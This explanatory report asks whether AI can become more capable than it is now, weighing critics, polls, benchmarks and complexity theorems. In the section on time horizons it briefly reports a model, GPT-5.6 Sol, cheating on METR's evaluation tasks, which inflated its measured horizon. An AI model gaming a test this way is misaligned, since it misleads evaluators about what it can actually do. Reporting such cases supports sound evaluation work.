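# Can AI Become More Capable Than It Is Now? The Case for a Limit, and Why People Believe in One

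## What does the claim say, and who holds it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that do work which takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a contract, writing software or diagnosing an illness. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public argument about AI has been about one kind of system, the large language model. Some people who look at these systems conclude that AI is already about as good as it can get. Many more hold much weaker views that sound similar: that the present method is nearing its limit, that progress will pause for some years, or that machines will never match people. Evidence that would settle one of these views is often irrelevant to another.

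### How these systems work and how they improve

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. A training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After trillions of fragments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Predicting text well requires knowing a good deal about its subject, so the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to work through a problem.

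Engineers call this stage pretraining. In post-training, they train the same network further to answer questions, reason and act. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers can improve an AI system in three ways. The most obvious is through training. They can use more computation ("training compute"), more data and a larger network, which is called scaling, and they can find training methods that get more out of the same resources. The second way is to use more computation when the finished model is running, which is called inference compute. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, known as a chain of thought, often solves problems that it gets wrong when it has to answer at once. The third is to leave the network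 unchanged and build better tools around it, such as a search engine, a program that runs the code the model writes, or a store of notes for long tasks. AI has reached its limit only if none of these can improve it further, so evidence that larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains than they used to supports only part of the claim.

"Capability" means what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, regardless of how many people use it or how much money it earns. Researchers compare capabilities by running different models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and flat scores after that reflect the limits of the test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across almost all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary a lot. AGI is a far higher bar than "better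 than what we have now", and treating the two as the same causes much confusion.

### Four claims, and a fifth view that people mistake for them

Let C(t) be the capability of the best AI system at date t, and let H be the human level.

The strict claim is that no AI system can ever be more capable than today's best: C(t) ≤ C(today) for every later t. This covers all future dates, companies and designs, so a single better system would refute it, even if that system were only slightly better or were not a language model. The claim also needs a fixed date. Someone who thought AI had peaked in August 2025 made a different claim from someone who thinks so in October 2026. Without a fixed date, a person could move "today" forward whenever a better system appeared, and the claim could never be refuted.

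The method claim is that large language models improved by scaling cannot become much more capable, though systems built another way might. A run of large gains from scaling, well past the point where the critic placed the limit, would refute it. A breakthrough built on different principles would not, and people who hold the claim would probably feel vindicated by one. It can be hard to tell whether a system still counts as "an LLM improved by scaling", for example when it has had heavy reinforcement learning and can run its own code. Critics who say in advance that such a system counts are making a risky and interesting prediction, but if they exclude it only after it has succeeded, they are just relabeling it.

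The stall claim is a forecast that progress will stop or slow sharply for some years, for practical reasons such as a shortage of money, data or electricity. It needs a threshold and a period, for example "less improvement in the next three years than in the last one", because without a period nothing could count against it. Several large gains within the period would refute the claim, though a single small one would not.

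The last claim, the human-level claim, is that AI will keep improving but will never match human intelligence, so C(t) < H at every date. Its holders expect steady progress, so only a system that reaches H would refute them. H has to mean intelligence in general, since computers passed the best human chess players in the 1990s.

If nothing can ever beat today's best system, then language models cannot go further, progress has stalled, and machines will never reach human level (unless today's best is already there). The strict claim therefore implies the other three, but none of them implies it. One better system would refute the strict claim without refuting the others, and a good argument for one of the others, such as the method claim, does not show that AI has peaked.

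C(t) is a simplification, because capability is not a single number. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that the model was marginally better than earlier ones in some uses and worse in others. A workable standard is to count a system as more capable if it can do important things that no earlier system could do, without losing anything comparable. By this standard, a mixed release may fail to refute the strict claim, but it doesn't confirm the claim either, because the next release might meet the standard.

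Another view is often grouped with these four. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, over decades, much as electricity did. They reason that an invention's effects lag behind it because someone has to turn the new method into a product, firms have to reorganise their work around the product, and regulators and customers have to come to trust it. Most of the delay comes in the later steps. All of this could be true even if capability rises quickly. Conversely, one reader who commented on Newport's post argued that if AI capabilities levelled out, the uses would still multiply, as they did with electricity. Because capability and social effect can grow at different rates, disappointing productivity or profits are weak evidence about what the systems can do.

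### When is a position defensible?

In this report, a position is defensible if an informed person can hold it on the evidence without special pleading, which means exempting your own view from a standard you apply to everyone else's. A sceptic does this by demanding that machines pass a certain test and then, when they pass, claiming that the test never measured anything. A believer does it by treating each impressive release as part of a trend and each disappointing one as noise. A defensible position can still be false, and two informed people can hold defensible positions that contradict each other.

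The more a position rules out, the more evidence it needs. The claim that AI cannot become more capable needs a reason that covers every future method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Physics supplies a few reasons of this kind. For example, the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, so an engineer can reject a new design without studying it. A defender of the strict claim needs a similar argument for AI, and also has to show that the limit sits at the level of the best current models. Some limit presumably exists, since physical resources are finite, but it would be a strange coincidence if a general law of computation placed it exactly where AI is now.

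The claim that AI will not soon become more capable needs much less support. Someone making it only has to identify a bottleneck and give some reason to think nobody will get around it in the time stated. A forecaster can do this honestly and still turn out wrong. Optimists' claims also differ in how much support they need. Somebody who says AI is certain to keep improving for decades has to rule out every obstacle, while somebody who expects next year's models to be better than this year's is making an ordinary forecast from experience.

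### Where the critics stand

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the most eminent of the sceptics. In early 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach "human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). His claim is limited to one method and a high target. He has since left Meta to found a company that pursues a different design, in which the system learns a model of how the physical world behaves, which suggests he thinks AI can still improve.

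Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was criticising neural networks long before ChatGPT, also argues about method. He wants to combine the networks with explicit symbols and rules, which earlier generations of AI researchers wrote by hand, and he thinks such hybrids could succeed where language models fail. Newport quotes his verdict on GPT-5, "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", and his remark that few of the companies using AI seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models did better on benchmarks. That remark may well have been true, but it concerns usefulness to businesses over a single year, so it doesn't establish a limit on what the next model can do.

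Newport comes closest to the popular version of the claim when he asks whether the AI now in use is "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". His title omits "for a while", but the text includes it, so he is asking about a temporary stall. He writes that the leaps in GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining bigger networks on more text. Some time after GPT-4, the companies found that this approach was yielding diminishing returns, and from about the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He argues that post-training improves products but doesn't produce the continued leaps that would justify the industry's promises.

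Newport is really arguing against those promises. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI is starting to beat humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Denying that is a claim about the present, so someone could think Amodei was badly wrong about 2025 and have no opinion about 2030. Newport also grants that post-training brings incremental gains, which makes his argument inconsistent with the strict claim. We would have to measure the gains since then to know whether they have been merely incremental.

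One reader commenting on Newport's post called its title "extremely misleading" because AI is a much broader category than LLMs, so a limit on language models would be "a very different claim" from a limit on AI. The reader was in effect separating the method claim from the strict one. Another reader, with a doctorate in a very narrow field, reported that ChatGPT was terrible at nearly everything in it, but this reader's employer provided only the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When urged to try the reasoning version of GPT-5, the reader did, and got a possibly better answer that was still full of confident nonsense and included fake references. The reader was right to test the view on a newer model and report the result. But neither result could show where the ceiling is, because the first concerned models that were no longer the best available and the second showed only how a newer one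 performs now.

Elsewhere online, people put the claim more bluntly. One forum user reports usually being the one to say that AI is already as good as it will get for a long while, a qualification similar to Newport's. A comment like this shows how people voice the claim, but not how many believe it.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, are harder to place because they reject the terms of the debate. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, and Bender often calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines". On their account, a model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding any of them, and making it bigger doesn't change that. They are in effect denying that the present kind of improvement leads to intelligence, which is closest to the human-level claim, at least for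 language models. Their argument has little bearing on capability measured by task performance, because a model that fixes more software bugs than its predecessor is more capable in that sense whether or not it understands anything.

None of these critics defends the strict claim, and it is hard to find a named expert who does. This is not very surprising, since most researchers who think current systems lack something also have an opinion about what it is, and so have a better system in mind. Commentators who label all of these people "denialists" are treating several conflicting positions as one.

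### What experts and the public expect

The best-known survey of researchers supports the method claim. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the widely quoted result that 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI approaches would produce AGI.

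Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76 percent may therefore rest on far fewer than 475 answers, from people who cared enough about AGI to choose the topic. AAAI also published the report in March 2025, before the release of GPT-5 and later models.

These researchers doubted the current method and, much like Marcus, had another in mind. On reasoning, 61.8 percent of the AAAI respondents said that symbolic techniques, meaning explicit logic and rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level. The chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents "capable of human-level performance or beyond". So the survey is not evidence that experts think AI has peaked.

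The Forecasting Research Institute asked another group of experts, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to estimate what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23 percent to choose "rapid" and 28 percent to choose "slow", which leaves roughly half for "moderate". In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days and weeks.

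The 28 percent can't be used to count the experts who foresee a halt, because the "slow" answer groups people who expect no further progress with people who expect a great deal. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030, or AGI outright. That is a fair point about how a casual reader will take the numbers. But the question asked for the best match among three options, so an expert who expected less than the slow scenario would still have picked "slow".

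Polls of the public have a similar problem, and small changes in wording can shift the answers considerably. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 61 percent rated the statement "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence" somewhat or very likely, an apparent majority for the human-level claim. But 64 percent of the same sample thought it likely that "AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can", and 63 percent that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. At least 24 percent must therefore have thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control. Both could be true, but a fair number of people were probably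 agreeing with whatever statement they were shown.

Jerry Hildenbrand, the columnist who reported the poll, insists that "machinery is not intelligent" and predicts in the same piece that AI will keep advancing. The two views are consistent, and it may be common to hold both.

Five months after the Yahoo poll, the same company asked the question the other way round. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten percent said it already was, 20 percent thought it very likely, 24 percent somewhat likely, 13 percent not very likely and 14 percent not likely at all. In total, 54 percent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so, whereas the Yahoo poll had found a majority for "never surpass". Opinion may have changed over the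 winter, but a gap this large seems more likely to come mostly from the wording.

A better survey question makes people choose between rival statements. Twice a year, YouGov asks 1,001 to 1,085 American adults which statement they agree with most for its tracker *Robot intelligence*. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the options, which are that most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to do so in the future, or that "Robots will never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". People can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". In YouGov's British tracker, half of respondents thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence and 19 percent thought they never would, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). Those figures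 are three years old, and "robots" may bring to mind something quite unlike a chatbot.

Other polls that people cite in this debate measure feelings about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a survey of 17 to 23 February, 63 percent of American adults said AI is advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace is about right, 2 percent said it is too slow, and 16 percent were unsure. Someone who thought AI had stopped advancing would have had no suitable answer. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and that only 21 percent trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. People who distrust AI's current output could hold any view about how good it will become.

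No pollster seems to have published a direct question about whether AI has peaked. YouGov came closest by asking how capable AI is at various jobs compared with professionals, and how capable it will be in ten years. If many people believed AI had peaked, the answers to the two questions should be similar. In August 2025, the 1,122 American adult citizens surveyed expected sizeable gains (YouGov, 2025). By spring 2026, the expected gains had shrunk, in some tasks to almost nothing. The table gives the percentage who rated AI much or somewhat better than professionals.

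| Task | August 2025: now | August 2025: in a decade | Spring 2026: now | Spring 2026: in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42 | 57 | 47 | 45 |
| Creating software | 29 | 44 | 34 | 37 |
| Conducting scientific research | 24 | 34 | 26 | 28 |
| Writing news articles | 17 | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20 | 32 | 22 | 31 |
| Driving cars | 16 | 23 | 14 | 22 |

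Taken at face value, the polls suggest that Americans in 2026 expected AI translators and programmers to be about as capable in ten years as they already were. I am wary of that reading, partly because the questions about current and future AI appear in opposite orders in the two polls. People who have just rated AI in ten years' time may rate current AI lower to leave room for growth.

Each respondent in 2026 also rated only a random 15 of the 22 tasks, so the margin of error for any single task is wider than the 3.8 points that YouGov gives for the whole sample. The highest possible rating was "much better than people", so anyone who already gave AI that rating could not record a further gain. Only 19 percent gave it for translation and 12 percent for software, and both shares rose by just two points when respondents were asked about AI a decade ahead. Some Americans may well expect a plateau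 in the jobs where they already rate AI most highly, but they still expect it to improve in driving and medical diagnosis, where they rate it lower.

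## Has AI stopped improving?

The claim that AI has already stopped improving is easier to check than some Americans' forecast that AI translators will be no better in ten years, because researchers have measured AI's recent performance fairly closely. As of mid-November 2026, none of the broad measures showed that improvement had stopped, though some of their flaws are big enough to change what the results mean.

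### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models released years apart is difficult because the newer ones score near the maximum on any test that suited the older ones. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. As long as enough models have taken several of the benchmarks, no single benchmark has to cover the whole range of ability.

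For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all of these together from the real scores. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, for example, a model at 140 would score about 12 percent, one at 150 would score 50 percent, and one at 160 would score about 88 percent. But models at 180 and 190 would both score over 99 percent, so Epoch could hardly tell them apart with this benchmark and would need a harder one.

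The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results come in, so old scores shift a little. GPT-4, for example, scores 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in another, while Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives it 122. The table shows the best score at several dates. Its last two rows come from later editions than the rest, so small gaps between rows don't mean much.

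| Date | Best model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 127 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Newport asked in August 2025 whether AI was about as good as it would be for a while. On this measure, it was not. AI gained 24 points in the fifteen months after GPT-5, compared with 20 in the nearly fourteen months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, to GPT-5.

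The index has shown a stall before. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the model that displaced it almost a year later scored only 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top as a record. By early 2024 the frontier had barely moved for a year, but that didn't mean it would stay there. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

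Short pauses are much harder to detect. Epoch's score for a recent model is uncertain by around three points in either direction, and if scores normally rise 14 points a year, a three-month halt would leave them only 3.5 points below the trend. If someone claims that AI stopped improving this summer, the index can't show whether they're right until months later.

### How long a task can AI finish?

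METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled people to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times. According to the blog emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Leaving out the failures probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are.

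METR then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

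METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction two months later cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours". From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four to five months. When Epoch launched its index, it noticed that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, this implies a doubling about every 130 days, close to the 129 days that METR's chart has shown since 2023.

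METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to challenge the best models. Its chart therefore can't show whether the horizon has grown since the spring, or how fast. Some people who expect AGI soon also expect this growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, finds that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and companies can no longer increase it so quickly.

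Cheating makes the top of the range even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours with the runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. The 270-hour figure is not a reliable measure of ability. But even the lower estimate is about three times GPT-5's horizon from the previous August, so the cheating casts doubt only on the size of the gain.

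Longer thinking seems unlikely to explain all of AI's recent progress, because the networks themselves can now do considerably more before they write anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model without letting it write out any reasoning, and puts its 50 percent horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right. Using data up to April 2026, the authors had earlier predicted that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

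### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the model later solved the only problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

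The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in June 2026. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could have solved them, the best model in 2025 would have solved only two or three of the 29 sound problems, or about 9 percent. Most of the rise from there to 97.6 percent must have come from better models rather than from the corrections.

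A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked this way. So we should expect faster gains on FrontierMath than in work where people disagree about what a good answer is.

### Leaked questions, faulty tests and higher bills

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies long used to advertise their coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found two faults in it. The leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which inflates their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores.

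The second fault can be mistaken for a limit on AI. If the tests for 82 of the 500 problems reject correct answers, a model that solves every sound problem but never happens to pass a faulty test will score about 84 percent. Globaia's chart shows the best score rising from 31 to 83 percent. Someone who saw scores level off there might have concluded that AI had stopped improving, when the faulty tests were holding the scores down. OpenAI later audited a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and reported faults there too.

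Leaked questions are a good reason to distrust any single score, but they explain the overall trend less well. Tuning models to benchmarks inflates their scores, but if developers tune about as hard every year, scores still rise only when the models improve. For tuning to explain the whole rise, developers would have had to tune harder each year across the fifty or so benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI acknowledges that tuning makes it overestimate some models, and that developers may report only their best results. To limit the effect of selective reporting, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

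Another complaint is that the newest models do better only because each answer costs more. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives this some support. It ranks the model first out of 74 for intelligence, with a score of 65, but also among the slowest and most expensive, at 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. (Scores from before November, when the company changed its index, aren't comparable.) But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures, on a test it chose to advertise, but if they are right, this gain didn't come from spending more on each answer.

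### Does the improvement show up in real work?

People who say that AI is "no better" often mean that it has had less effect than they were told it would. Probably the best evidence of this comes from the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

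A discussion under a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa offers a simple explanation. If coding is only half of a project and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double output. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, output grows by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If we treat the 180 percent rise as coding that goes 2.8 times as fast, and assume that coding is 36 percent of the work behind a release, releases would rise by 30 percent, as the economists found. The 36 percent is chosen to fit, so this doesn't prove the explanation, but it shows that a large gain in capability is compatible with a modest gain in output.

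Downloads depend on how much software people want, and a thirty percent increase in apps doesn't give people more time to use them. Many of the extra releases may also not be worth downloading, but that wouldn't mean this year's models are no better than last year's.

The economic evidence is also mixed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Revenue measures capability no better than downloads do, but a sceptic who cites the downloads should also mention the revenue.

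Ramez Naam's evidence is a harder problem for the optimists because it concerns capability. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the rapid gains on tidy test problems aren't carrying over to at least one kind of demanding real work. These results cover one set of tasks at one company, so they can't cancel out the gains elsewhere, but they make it risky to assume that a model with a higher index score is better at everything.

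There are other signs of uneven progress. In July 2026 Epoch launched a benchmark that uses a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. Many users, such as people who use AI to write emails, will also notice little difference between the latest models. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that Claude Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends it for long or difficult tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives some scores for such tasks. On a test of long coding projects, Fable 5.2 reached 69.9 percent, up from 56.3 for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only in September. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent.

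### Systems that the public can't use

The strict claim is about the best AI system in existence, released or not, so a capable system that a company keeps to itself counts against the claim if the evidence for it is good. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Outsiders can run these checks without access to the model and without having to trust OpenAI.

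A Lean check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI says that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. We also can't infer much about reliability from a count of successes unless we know how many attempts failed, what they cost and how much people helped. So the manuscripts are decent evidence that a company can have a more capable system than the ones it sells, but we can't tell from them how much more capable it is.

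Outside testers can't settle this question. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, because the company had not released it publicly. METR's staff, however, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

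On this scale, an unchanged pace would be 1 and a halt would be 0. The main estimate, 1.9, comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its recent speed came from catching up, and 1.4 may be closer to the truth. If the rivals' earlier models were more heavily tuned to benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. People can reasonably doubt that progress has sped up, but none of these figures is close to 0.

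According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a single jump with Claude Mythos no longer explains the pace of AI progress once unreleased internal models are included. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had otherwise not changed.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and stood to gain from appearing to speed up. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

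The staff interviews show the same gap between effort and results as the software releases do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models were improving about twice as fast. The employees may well have overestimated their productivity, but even a real 12-fold gain would speed up model progress by less than that if other parts of the research were slower to change.

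### How far does a trend support its own continuation?

A long run of improvement is some reason to expect more, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that puts a number on it. Suppose that a run has lasted for a time T, and that all we know is that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. If its total length is L, then the fraction that has already passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The run ends within a further time t only if L is less than T + t, which means that the fraction already passed is more than T/(T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), or

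t / (T + t)

If the run of AI progress began with GPT-4, about 3.5 years ago, the chance that it ends within the next six months is 0.5/4, or 12.5 percent. But we could just as well start in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The run is then 14 years long, and the chance is 0.5/14.5, or about 3.4 percent. We could also start with the first reasoning models in September 2024, which gives about 19 percent.

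These calculations differ only in their start dates. The rule uses only the length of the run, which depends on what we think has been improving, so it would be easy to choose a start date that gives the answer you want. The 2012 date suits the progress of neural networks in general. The 2024 date suits one way of training language models, which could stop producing gains while neural networks keep improving by other means. Even the GPT-4 date is a poor fit, because the best score on Epoch's index hardly rose for the first year.

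The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too. People tend to ask whether AI has peaked just after a disappointing release, and whether it is taking off just after an impressive one. The rule also ignores everything we know about causes, such as how much money and electricity the companies have. It is mainly useful for stopping people from claiming too much. Counting from GPT-4, the rule gives a 74 percent chance that the run ends within ten years, so three and a half good years do not guarantee a good decade. Optimists who extrapolate need this warning as much as anyone. Cotra (2026) writes in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She does call the extrapolation naive, and it depends on a speed-up that is only about a year old.

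If the run did end next spring, that wouldn't show that AI can't become more capable. Investors might have lost patience, or governments might have intervened. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If the companies did as he asked, Epoch's curve would flatten because they had chosen to slow down. Similarly, nobody walked on the Moon for more than fifty years after 1972, even though twelve people had already shown it was possible.

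## Do mathematical theorems set a ceiling on what these systems can do?

A theorem might show that AI cannot improve, even though a flat curve would not. Researchers have proved that there are several things language models can't do, and some of the proofs seem to support the strict claim. Most of the mathematics is correct, but the assumptions often describe something much more restricted than the AI systems people use.

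### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural network made of stacked layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at the same time, then passes its results to the next layer. This parallel design makes training on huge amounts of text practical, but it also limits the model to a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces its next token (a word or part of a word). A longer text increases the amount of computation in each layer without adding layers.

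Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Threshold circuits use gates that output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.

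Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the proof builds a small circuit to compute each operation in a layer, then joins these circuits together. Layers have to average long lists of numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of steps, so a network with a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with the number of binary digits growing only as the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption matters little in practice, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use.

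One example of what this rules out is tracking the order of five numbered balls through a long series of swaps. If the balls start as 12345 and we swap those in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the order becomes 32145, then 32541, and finally 34521, so ball 5 ends up in third place. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use a puzzle of this kind in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. Someone who updates the order after each swap can handle a thousand of them, but a transformer that has to answer in one pass would run out of layers.

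It could take a shortcut. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more. The required depth grows slowly, but it does grow, so any fixed number of layers eventually falls short. (With four balls there is a trick that avoids the growth. Five is the smallest number for which nobody knows one.)

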